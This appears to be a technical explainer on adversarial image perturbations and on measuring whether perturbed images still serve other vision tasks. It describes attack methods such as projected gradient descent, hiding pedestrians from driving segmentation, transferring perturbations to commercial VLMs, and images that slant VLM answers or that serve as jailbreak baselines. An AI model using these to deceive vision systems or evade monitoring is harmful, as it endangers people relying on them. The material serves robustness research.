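# Whether adversarial image perturbations leave images usable for other vision tasks

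## What does it mean for a perturbed image to stay usable?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's output. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon, though it still looked like a panda to a person.

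Researchers mostly test whether these perturbations succeed as attacks. But the same photograph may go through an object detector, a captioning model and a chatbot that answers questions about it, and the perturbation is usually meant to change only one of their outputs. The target task is the task or question whose output the perturbation is meant to change. A non-target task is any other task or question the image may serve. Usability is how well the perturbed image still serves the non-target tasks.

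A driver-assistance system might pass a street photograph with parked cars and a pedestrian to a segmentation network, a model that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. An attacker might want to remove the pedestrian from the network's output. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this attack on Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs. Labelling the pedestrian is the target task here. Non-target tasks include labelling the cars and the road, estimating the distance to the nearest car, and answering a question about its colour.

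### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The perturbed photograph is x+δ, where x is the clean photograph and δ is the perturbation. A colour photograph stores three numbers per pixel, each usually between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much each number can change, so a budget of 10/255 allows up to ten steps in either direction. Metzen and colleagues used that budget and describe the noise as perceptible only on closer inspection. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, show examples at 2/255 and 4/255, and recent attacks on commercial chatbots use up to 16/255. The panda perturbation was smaller than one step and so cannot be stored in a standard PNG file, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, which means that perturbations for photographs people save and share have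 to be larger.

To find δ, the attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only these directions and moves every pixel value by the full ε at once. It is quick and crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the obvious refinement, many smaller steps, and notes that it gives better results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a case for this multi-step form, projected gradient descent, as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For an attacker who wants a particular output, one step reads:

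δ ← clip( δ − α · sign( ∇ loss( f(x+δ), desired output ) ) )

Here f is the model, α is the step size, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. Metzen and colleagues took 60 steps of one unit each. They wanted the network to output the same labels it gave the clean photograph, except that each pedestrian pixel would get the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that changes this small can affect a model because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at a budget of 1/255 the sum changes by about 590m, although no value moves by more than one step. Random noise of the same size changes the sum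 much less because its effects tend to cancel. The perturbation works because it is aligned with one model's weights, so this calculation doesn't show how it would affect a model with different weights.

### Open models, closed models and transfer

The recipe above requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters or at least its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. The attacker usually gets around this by transfer, which means computing δ on a surrogate (an open model that stands in for the closed one) and then submitting the perturbed image to the closed model. A held-out model is one that played no part in computing δ.

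Perturbations computed on open models transfer fairly well to current commercial ones. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open surrogate models to compute perturbations with a budget of 16/255, each meant to make one photograph pass for another. In August 2026 they tested the perturbed images on five commercial models. The attack succeeded on 66.7% of images on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They counted a success when another language model judged that the description of the perturbed image shared the subject of the intended one. The only prompt asked for a short description, so these results don't show how the models would have answered a narrower question about the original scene.

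### One image behind every question

The commercial systems in that experiment are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and answer in text. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical VLM as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer. Many systems use the image encoder from CLIP, a model that links images to text.

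*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the structure as answer = decoder( text encoder(question) ⊕ image encoder(image) ), where ⊕ joins the two embeddings end to end. The image encoder never receives the question, so any change the perturbation makes to its output reaches the decoder for every question about the image, whether the user asks about the pedestrian, the cars or the weather. This can help an attacker who cannot know what people will ask, but it makes it difficult to change only one answer, because that answer has no separate channel.

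A perturbation that changes a model's answer to one prompt may leave its answers to other prompts intact. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) tested whether a single image can mislead a VLM under all prompts, and found that straightforward methods carried over from one prompt to another only to a limited extent. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) attributes this to the model's word probabilities, which often still follow the original image. Both papers treat the limited transfer as a defect of the attack and propose stronger methods. It is good for usability, although the perturbations were not designed to preserve other answers.

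### Looks, agreement and correctness

Sometimes "usable" means only that the image looks the same to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish two standards in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An indistinguishable perturbation is one that a person cannot detect. A content-preserving perturbation may be plainly visible as long as the content survives; for example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. On either standard, people must still be able to recognise the cars, the road and the pedestrian in the street photograph, even though the attack hides the pedestrian from the network.

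An image that looks good to people may still be unsuitable for a vision model. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined an attack on networks that remove rain from photographs. The attack kept the pixel error in the cleaned photograph low while raising a feature-based error, so that the photograph looked fine to people but could make a segmentation network perform poorly.

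Agreement is the degree to which a model's output on the perturbed image matches its output on the clean one. In the street photograph, every pixel that the network labelled "car" or "road" in the clean image must keep that label. If the network mistook a parked van for a building in the clean image, it must make the same mistake in the perturbed one. The pedestrian's pixels must take some other label, and nearest-neighbour filling often gives them a believable one. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports examples in which the other classes were completely preserved and the resulting map of the scene was plausible but wrong.

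Metzen and colleagues measured how far a network's labels for a perturbed photograph agreed with its original labels. They computed one pattern for all photographs and tested it on photographs not used to compute it. The pattern hid 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrian, and 86% of the other pixels kept their original label. Patterns tailored to a single photograph hid pedestrians and preserved the other labels almost perfectly.

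Correctness compares the output with labels that people have supplied. By this standard, the network must label the van a vehicle, whatever it predicted for the van before the attack. The pedestrian's pixels should still be labeled "person", but a successful attack makes the network mislabel them by design, so we can require correctness only for the cars and the road. The comparison also treats the human label of the clean image as the truth for the perturbed one, a convention that *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* states explicitly for classifiers. This is reasonable while people see the same thing in both images, but it becomes less reliable when the perturbation budget is large or people have only a moment to look.

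Agreement and correctness can differ widely. On clean photographs, the network that Metzen and colleagues attacked reached an intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together) of only 64.8% with the human labels. Some of the 86% of pixels that kept their label must therefore have kept a wrong one, and some of the 14% that changed may have changed for the better. Guo and colleagues chose correctness for their attack, requiring that the loss on each non-target task, computed against the true labels, not rise above its value on the clean image. A perturbation that relabelled many car pixels and happened to improve the labelling would meet this condition but still score badly on agreement.

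### Who needs the image to stay usable

An attacker who wants to avoid notice needs the rest of the output to look normal. Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if it raises no suspicion in the people who monitor the system, at least on a cursory look. The change to the image must be subtle, and the output must mostly match what a person would expect of the scene. They say their pedestrian attack falls somewhat short because the resulting segmentation looks patchy on closer inspection. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical vehicle whose pedestrian segmentation fails while its depth estimates stay intact, so that no obvious system-wide failure reveals the attack. Metzen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on an automated driving system, and their own method needs precise control over the digital image.

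Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers need stealth as often as the literature assumes. Their counterexample is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. Unlike the driving scenario, attacks of this kind do happen. Here an image is usable if people can enjoy the content, and agreement between model outputs matters little.

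The owner of a photograph may want friends to see all of it but machines to read only part of it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider this problem for images that people share within a limited circle. Blurring or masking would spoil such an image for the circle too, and the parts that are not private can still be useful for captions and for answering questions. They therefore want to hide a chosen region, such as a pedestrian, from a vision-language model (VLM) while the VLM still answers every prompt about the rest accurately. However, their formula rewards similarity between the VLM's answers for the clean and perturbed images rather than their accuracy. If the VLM describes the clean photograph badly, a similar description of the perturbed one still satisfies the formula.

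To judge how much an attack harms other vision tasks, a neutral evaluator needs to compare the change in a model's output with a baseline, such as the change caused by ordinary edits. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large image encoders from OpenAI and Meta against nine kinds of ordinary edit, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. They found that the encoders were generally not robust, because the edits shifted the embeddings and lowered accuracy on tasks that depend on them. If an adversarial perturbation changes a caption no more than saving the file again would, it makes little sense to blame the perturbation.

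### Usable for which tasks, and on which models

Whether a perturbed image stays usable depends on the dataset it comes from and the network that processes it. The pattern that hides pedestrians did somewhat worse when Metzen and colleagues applied it to CamVid, a different collection of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the rest. Changing the network can do far more damage. Another of their patterns made the attacked network output one fixed street scene whatever the photograph showed, and the output matched that scene in 91% of pixels. When they added this pattern to photographs for PSPNet, a different segmentation network, it damaged the output without producing the intended scene. PSPNet's overlap with the human labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its overlap with the intended scene was only 9.5%. They did not report this test for the pedestrian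 pattern, so it isn't safe to assume that the pattern would still preserve most of the labels for cars and roads on another network.

Some questions are also hard to classify as target or non-target. If a perturbation is meant to hide a pedestrian, "Is there a pedestrian?" is clearly a target question and "What colour is the nearest car?" is clearly a non-target one. "Should the driver brake?" depends on the pedestrian, so an answer that stayed right would show that the perturbation had failed to hide the pedestrian. Evaluators have to classify such questions before counting them.

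Zhang and colleagues' attack targets the answers to every question about an image, not just some of them. Their perturbations give each answer a chosen slant, such as an optimistic reading of a stock chart, but the answer must still be an appropriate response to the question. The image stays usable to the extent that the answers are otherwise sound.

Most published work checks perturbed images on only a few tasks. Guo and colleagues, for example, use segmentation, depth estimation, and predicting the direction each surface faces on the indoor photographs in NYUv2. When they attack segmentation and the other two tasks still work, the image is usable for those two on the network they tested. Finding out whether a VLM would still describe the room correctly takes a separate measurement.

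## Does an image that looks unchanged still work for other tasks?

The simplest check on a perturbed image is to measure how far its pixels or embeddings have moved from those of the clean image, which doesn't require running any task. But several experiments show that an image can change little and still become unusable for other tasks, or change a lot and remain usable.

### Five ways to compare two images

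The perturbation budget ε already supplies one comparison, but it leaves out how many pixel values changed, and where.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the typical change instead. To compute it, square the change in every pixel value, average the squares and take the root. The result is the root mean square error (RMSE), and

PSNR = 20 · log10( 255 / RMSE )

in decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. A perturbation that moves every value by 32 steps has a PSNR of about 18 decibels; one that moves every value by 2 steps has about 42. The arrangement of the changes makes no difference. Darkening a whole photograph by ten steps and covering it in speckle of ten steps both give 28 decibels, though most people would mind the speckle more.

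The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an attempt to get closer to what people see. It compares small windows at the same position in the two images, x and y:

SSIM = [ (2μxμy + c1)(2σxy + c2) ] / [ (μx² + μy² + c1)(σx² + σy² + c2) ]

The μ terms are the average brightness in each window, the σ² terms are the variances, σxy is the covariance, and c1 and c2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Uniform darkening barely affects SSIM, while speckle on a smooth sky lowers it sharply.

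Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network. It runs both images through an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG and combines the differences in the classifier's internal activations into one distance, using weights fitted to human judgements. A lower distance means the images are more similar. LPIPS matches human judgements better than SSIM does. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared both metrics with human ratings in 12,227 cases where the raters agreed unanimously on which of two distorted images was closer to an original. LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with the raters in 92% of cases and SSIM in 81%.

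Embedding similarity compares images as an image encoder represents them, not as people see them. If u and v are the encoder's embeddings of the clean and perturbed images, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. This is the measure closest to usability, because a VLM's answer depends on the encoder's output. But the score is specific to one encoder, and it reduces hundreds of numbers to one.

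### Same budget, different answers

Zhang and colleagues, whose perturbations slant a VLM's answers while keeping them responsive to the question, measured both similarity and answers on the same images. They took ten photographs from the public datasets MS COCO and five from ImageNet, also public, and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each photograph. They used 40% of the questions to compute the perturbations and tested on the rest. The twelve slants included a positive or negative tone, a reply in Spanish or French, a political leaning and an advertisement at the end of the answer. They targeted three open VLMs (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP) with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

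They compared the results with three baselines. The first was an unrelated photograph. The second was the same photograph after an ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression, blur, a colour change, a mirror flip, a shift or rotation, or a change of perspective. The third was a set of "jailbreak" images from an earlier attack, which pushes a VLM towards fixed harmful text whatever the picture shows. The jailbreak images had the same perturbation budget of 32/255 and looked similar to the clean photographs, but they were not optimised to produce answers about the picture.

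ChatGPT also judged, yes or no, whether each answer was relevant to the labelled subject of the image and addressed the question. It accepted 98% to 100% of the answers to clean images, about 96% on average of the answers to the self-interpreting images, and none of the answers to the jailbreak images on any of the three VLMs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation budget is not enough to preserve what an image means to a model, and the result supports this. The self-interpreting images did better because they were optimized with a loss that rewarded answers to real questions about the photograph.

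The 96% refers to relevant answers, which may still be wrong. For example, a VLM that calls a blue car red has given a relevant reply to a question about the car's colour. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much information about the image is lost. How far to trust a language model as a judge is a separate problem.

Some perturbations had little effect on LLaVA. The one for Spanish produced Spanish in only 21% of answers, and the one for a negative tone raised negative answers from 3% to 5%. Answers tend to stay relevant when a perturbation hardly affects them, so MiniGPT-4 provides better evidence. It replied in Spanish 80% of the time, and the judge still found an average of 98% of its answers relevant to the clean image across the three language slants.

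In a second test, each VLM was asked whether the label described the image. LLaVA answered yes for 96% of the perturbed images and 100% of the clean ones, and MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 67% of the perturbed images and 69% of the clean ones. InstructBLIP fell from 93% on clean images to 83% on perturbed ones, which may mean the images lost content that the relevance score missed, although its results varied a great deal. On jailbreak images, LLaVA answered yes 30% of the time, MiniGPT-4 10% and InstructBLIP 0%.

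Zhang and colleagues also applied perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 to other VLMs. LLaVA's share of positive answers rose from 13% to 47%, while GPT-4o showed no such rise. They reported only the slant of the answers for this test, so it remains open whether a held-out model's answers also stay relevant.

### Embedding similarity is a weak guide to the answers

The similarity scores from the same experiment look less reassuring than the relevance scores. Each row below compares one kind of image with the clean photograph.

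| Compared with the clean photograph | Embedding similarity, MiniGPT-4 | Embedding similarity, LLaVA | Embedding similarity, InstructBLIP | SSIM | Answers judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.181 | about 0.00 | not applicable |
| Jailbreak image | 0.393 | 0.311 | 0.162 | 0.17–0.19 | 0% |
| Self-interpreting image | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0.35–0.37 | about 96% |
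| Augmented copy | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.427 | 0.38–0.39 | not reported |

Zhang and colleagues take the scores as evidence that their perturbations preserve the content of the image, with some loss. The SSIM scores are consistent with this, but the embedding similarities fit it rather badly. On MiniGPT-4, the self-interpreting images score 0.580, which is closer to the score for unrelated photographs than to the score for augmented copies. From that score alone, one would expect poor answers, but nearly all the answers were relevant. On LLaVA, the scores for images with about 96% relevant answers and images with none differ by 0.024, while the scores of the self-interpreting images alone have a standard deviation of 0.077.

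The augmented copies are also a questionable basis for comparison. SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both images, so a mirror flip or a shift lowers it without changing what the photograph shows. An SSIM of 0.35 is close to the augmentation average of 0.38 largely because that average is so low. Copies altered only by JPEG compression would almost certainly have had a much higher average.

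The paper also gives two different values for the embedding baseline. In a later test of a possible defence, Zhang and colleagues again compared clean photographs with copies altered by the same six kinds of edit, and the average on MiniGPT-4 was 0.860 instead of 0.685. They do not reconcile the two figures. If the higher one is right, their perturbed images are much further from ordinary edits than they appear in the table.

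That later test also gives scores for each type of edit. A mirror flip scores 0.990 on MiniGPT-4 but 0.322 on LLaVA. So a similarity of about 0.3 on LLaVA might mean that the photograph was mirrored, that it was slanted, or that the model gives no relevant answers about it at all.

Ordinary edits behave more predictably. Liu and colleagues, who found that such edits shift embeddings and lower accuracy, also asked whether the size of the shift predicts the loss. They applied each kind of edit at five strengths and measured how far the resulting embeddings spread. One of their measures takes the two least similar versions of a photograph:

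spread = (1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

It runs from 0, when all versions have the same embedding, to 1, when two of them point in opposite directions. It understates some kinds of scatter. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle score only 0.75, although they could hardly be more dispersed. Liu and colleagues therefore added DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which is 1 in this example.

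Both measures tracked the damage closely. With a CLIP encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4% for clean photographs, 67.3% after contrast changes and 59.0% after glass blur, an effect like looking through frosted glass. Across the nine kinds of edit, the correlation between average spread and average loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94 for two datasets and two classifiers. The pattern was the same for depth estimation, where simulated frost moved the embeddings most and raised the error most, from 0.35 to 0.47.

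Each of those correlations uses nine points, one per kind of edit. They show that edits that move embeddings further do more harm on average, but not that this distance predicts the harm to a particular image. Liu and colleagues tested prediction for individual images by fitting a straight line on half of the test images and using it to predict accuracy on edited versions of each remaining image. They report low errors.

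They leave adversarial perturbations to future work, and there is good reason to doubt that the relation would hold for them. The cosine measures how far an embedding has moved, but not in which direction. Unlike compression or fog, an attacker chooses a direction that will change the output. The LLaVA figures are what one would expect if direction matters, because the embeddings of two sets of images had moved almost equally far, but only one set still drew relevant answers.

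There is also no similarity threshold that works everywhere. For JPEG compression, Liu and colleagues report an average DivergenceRadius of 0.084 with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Any two versions of a photograph with that radius have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues report 0.417 for JPEG copies on LLaVA. A score of 0.9 would be poor compared with Liu's result but excellent compared with Zhang's.

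### Visible changes that leave the output alone

A large change to an image can also do no damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, construct what they call harmless perturbations, which leave a given network's output unchanged however large they are.

Suppose a network's first layer passes on only the sum of two neighbouring pixel values. Raising one by 50 and lowering the other by 50 keeps the sum the same, so every later layer receives the same input. More generally, a linear first layer computes Ax, where x contains the n pixel values and A is a matrix with m rows. If Aδ = 0, then A(x+δ) = Ax, so adding δ to the image has no effect, and neither does adding 2δ. Such perturbations exist whenever n is larger than m, and they form a space of n − m dimensions if the rows of A are linearly independent.

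This also explains why the size of an adversarial perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. Any perturbation is the sum of a harmless part and a part perpendicular to the harmless space. Only the second part affects the network's output, but the perturbation budget and PSNR include both. An attacker could add a large harmless pattern to a small adversarial one, and the image would look far worse to people while the output stayed the same as with the small pattern alone.

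Chen and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. Harmless perturbations lowered SSIM to 0.47 without reducing accuracy, while random noise left SSIM higher, at 0.68, but reduced accuracy by 32%. Choosing by SSIM would therefore favor the noisy images, on which the classifier did worse. LPIPS, another measure of visual similarity, gave the opposite ranking, with a distance of 0.20 for the harmless perturbations and 0.30 for the noise. High SSIM doesn't ensure that captions stay the same either, since images with Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' privacy perturbations have high SSIM but captions that differ from the originals.

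The guarantee holds only if the layer has more inputs than outputs, and many first layers have fewer. A standard ResNet-50 takes 150,528 values from a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer produces 802,816. To test their formula on convolutional networks, Chen and colleagues changed the spacing at which the first layer samples the image, which changes the number of outputs. If a linear layer has no harmless perturbations, they look for the least harmful one, the direction that changes the layer's output least. At the largest size they tested, this perturbation moved ResNet-50's outputs by about 0.01 on average, compared with 5.0 for random noise. Later layers can also discard information, but what they discard may depend on the photograph.

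Computing the perturbation also requires the network's parameters. Pixel values in a stored image must stay between 0 and 255, which limits the perturbation's size even though the algebra allows any size.

Results for non-target tasks are mixed. If a captioning model and a depth estimator share the first layer, a perturbation that is harmless to that layer is harmless to both. A network with different parameters usually has a different set of harmless perturbations. When Chen and colleagues added one network's harmless perturbations to images for another, the second network's outputs changed significantly. They suggest using this effect to identify models, but it is a serious limitation for someone who wants an image to remain usable everywhere.

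### Perceptual metrics can be attacked too

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute perturbations against it. In 2023, Ghildyal and Liu tested such attacks on cases where human raters had unanimously agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They perturbed the closer image to make the metric rank it as the more distant one. Using projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of about 4/255, they reversed 54% of the SSIM rankings that had matched the raters' choices and 78% of the matching rankings from LPIPS with AlexNet. They judged the changes imperceptible by looking at the images themselves and did not run a new study with raters.

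LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM did on clean comparisons, but it was easier to fool, and changing a single pixel reversed 82% of its correct rankings. Most of these tests used images of 64 by 64 pixels. On a different collection of 256 by 256 images, the gradient attack reversed 73% of the rankings for LPIPS, 37% for SSIM, and 4% for DISTS, another learned metric.

These attacks do not show that LPIPS fails on every adversarial image, and there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation computed to change a caption to distort an LPIPS score. The risk is greater when someone includes LPIPS in the loss to keep a perturbation inconspicuous and then cites a good LPIPS score as proof that it is. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse and made the less similar image score as the closer one. Using a different metric for the final check helps only partly. In a test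 on 2,726 selected cases, their strongest perturbations against LPIPS with AlexNet also reversed 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG and 26% of those by SSIM.

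## How is overlap between clean and perturbed predictions calculated?

An evaluator runs a model on the clean image and on the perturbed one, scores how much the two outputs overlap, and averages the scores over many images. This needs no human labels, but the model, its settings and any prompt have to stay the same in both runs.

### Masks and boxes

A segmentation network's output for one object or class is a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to that object or class. If A is the mask from the clean image and B the mask from the perturbed one, the two usual scores are

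IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / ( |A| + |B| )

where the bars count pixels. Both scores are 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no pixel in common. If both masks are empty, the formulas give 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand what such a pair scores. For boxes, areas replace pixel counts.

Suppose a detector draws a 100 by 100 pixel box around a car in the clean image, and the same box 10 pixels further to the right in the perturbed one. The boxes share 90 × 100 = 9,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000 pixels. The IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82, and the Dice score is 18,000/20,000, or 0.90.

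For a single pair, Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores carry the same information and Dice is never the lower one. This conversion does not hold for averages. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Budathoki and Dhakal, 2025) reports both scores for a model that outlines body parts and lesions from a text prompt. On clean endoscopy images, the model's average IoU with the human labels was 82.7% and its average Dice score was 88.8%, but applying the formula to the average IoU gives 90.5%. One would expect a gap in this direction if the IoU varies from image to image, because the formula is a curve rather than a straight line.

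Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over N pairs:

mIoU = (1/N) · Σ IoU(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

Papers differ in what they average over. Some compute IoU on one mask per image and average over the images, while evaluations on street scenes usually pool the pixels of each class and then average over the classes. The second method gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Suppose a network divides a photograph of 100,000 pixels into five classes, and the perturbation changes the label of all 1,000 bicycle pixels to road. The other 99% of the pixels keep their labels, but the IoU for bicycle is 0 and the class average drops to about 0.80.

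### Matching detections and comparing tags

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The two lists may differ in length and order, so the evaluator has to match them first. The usual procedure takes the perturbed detections in order of confidence and pairs each with the unclaimed clean detection of the same class that overlaps it most, provided the IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. With the clean detections standing in for labels,

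precision = matched pairs / all detections in the perturbed image

recall = matched pairs / all detections in the clean image

In the example below, the detector finds three objects in each image. It loses one and gains another.

| Clean image | Perturbed image | IoU | Match at 0.5 | Match at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | Near car, box shifted | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| Far car | Far car, box smaller | 0.60 | yes | no |
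| Bicycle | nothing | none | no | no |
| nothing | Traffic sign | none | no | no |

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, two detections match, so precision and recall are both 2/3. At 0.75, the same boxes give 1/3 for both. The average IoU of the two matched cars is 0.71. If the missing bicycle counts as a zero, the average over the three clean detections is 0.47, so a paper that reports an average IoU for detections needs to state whether unmatched detections count as zeros.

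Average precision does not depend on a single confidence cut-off. The evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, records the precision at each level of recall, and averages the results. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over the classes.

For models that return only labels or tags, without positions, the Jaccard coefficient measures overlap in the same way as IoU, but with tags in place of pixels. If the clean image gets the tags road, car, tree and pedestrian, and the perturbed one gets bicycle instead of pedestrian, the sets share three of five distinct tags and score 0.6. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) applies the coefficient to the sets of test questions that a language model and its compressed versions answered wrongly, and finds little overlap. The same calculation would show whether a model makes the same mistakes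 on perturbed images as on clean ones.

### Leaving out what the perturbation was meant to change

A perturbation that hides a pedestrian has to change the labels predicted for the pedestrian's pixels, so a usability score should exclude those pixels. For example, a network might label a street photograph of 100,000 pixels as 60,000 road, 30,000 car and 10,000 person. An ideal perturbation makes the network label every person pixel as road and changes no other labels. The IoU is then 0 for person, 1 for car and 60,000/70,000, or 0.86, for road, which has gained the pedestrian's pixels. The mean is 0.62, whereas a perturbation that did nothing would score 1, so the mean penalises the ideal perturbation for hiding the pedestrian.

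Dropping the person class from the average is not enough. Road keeps its 0.86 and the mean only rises to 0.93. The evaluator has to take the pixels themselves out of both masks. If T is the target region,

IoU outside T = |(A ∩ B) \ T| / |(A ∪ B) \ T|

where "\ T" means "without the pixels in T". Road and car now both score 1.

For detections, the evaluator deletes the target from the clean list and ignores any new detection mostly inside the target region, since the attacker may have wanted a replacement label there. If the bicycle in the earlier example was the target, recall at 0.5 rises from 2/3 to 2/2. Precision rises from 2/3 to 2/2 if the traffic sign appeared where the bicycle was, but stays at 2/3 if it appeared elsewhere. For tags, deleting "pedestrian" from the clean set raises the score from 3/5 to 3/4.

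Metzen and colleagues report two percentages, one for the pedestrians they try to hide and one for everything else. They also vary a weight in the perturbation's loss that sets how much hiding pedestrians counts relative to preserving the rest. As the weight changes, one percentage rises and the other falls.

| Weight on hiding pedestrians | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
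| none (all pixels count equally) | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Pedestrians take up a small part of most street photographs, so a single percentage over all pixels would rank the attacks as the right-hand column does, with the weakest first.

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, use the same split for an attack that replaces each pedestrian or rider label with the network's second-ranked label. On Cityscapes, the attack changed the labels of 74.7% of the target pixels as intended and preserved those of 91.4% of the others. On BDD100K, another collection of street scenes, it changed fewer target labels as intended (66.6%) but preserved more of the others (97.1%).

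The boundary of the target region is also a choice. Metzen and colleagues define the region as the pixels that the network labelled as pedestrian in the clean image. If the network missed a pedestrian there, those pixels count as background, and missing the pedestrian again raises the perturbation's score. Having a person draw the region would avoid this, but the measure would then need human labels.

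### Agreement can be low while accuracy stays put

Researchers who compress images and video for software to analyse, a field known as video coding for machines, face the same choice between the model's own output and human labels. Fischer, Hofbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Video Coding for Machines without Ground Truth*, set the two measures side by side. In the terms used here,

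correctness = m( f(Î), G )

agreement = m( f(Î), f(I) )

where I is the original image, Î the compressed one, f the model, G the human labels and m a score such as mean IoU. Agreement is 1 when the compression changes nothing. Correctness can't exceed what the model manages, which for the segmentation network in their test was about 70% on uncompressed images.

The argument for measuring agreement is that it isolates the effect of changing the image. *On Annotation-free Optimization of Video Coding for Machines* (2024) points out that a loss computed against human labels also includes mistakes the model makes anyway, so only part of the loss is due to compression. The same applies to perturbations. The argument for measuring correctness is that users of the image want right answers and lose nothing when a wrong answer changes.

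Accuracy figures put only loose limits on agreement. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy p on clean images and q on perturbed ones, and let b be the share of questions it gets right both times. It then gets 1 − p − q + b wrong both times. With two possible answers, it gives the same answer exactly when it is right both times or wrong both times, so

agreement = 1 − p − q + 2b

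The share b can't exceed the smaller of p and q, and when p + q is at least 1 it can't fall below p + q − 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

p + q − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

If a model's accuracy is 80% on clean images and 78% on perturbed ones, its two sets of predictions can agree on anywhere from 58% to 98% of the questions, so the perturbation may have changed as few as 2% of the answers or as many as 42%. Even if both accuracies are 80%, up to 40% of the answers may have changed. These limits also hold when there are more than two possible answers, but the formula for agreement then needs a correction for questions to which the model gives two different wrong answers.

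Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual predictions change, at least when researchers change the model instead of the image. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressing a language model flipped similar numbers of answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original model. In half of these, more than 7% of the items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme one, 17% of the items went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right, but that test had only 198 items, and exact ties are more likely in small samples.

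Raw agreement has a floor that depends on accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare neural networks with people and correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

chance = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

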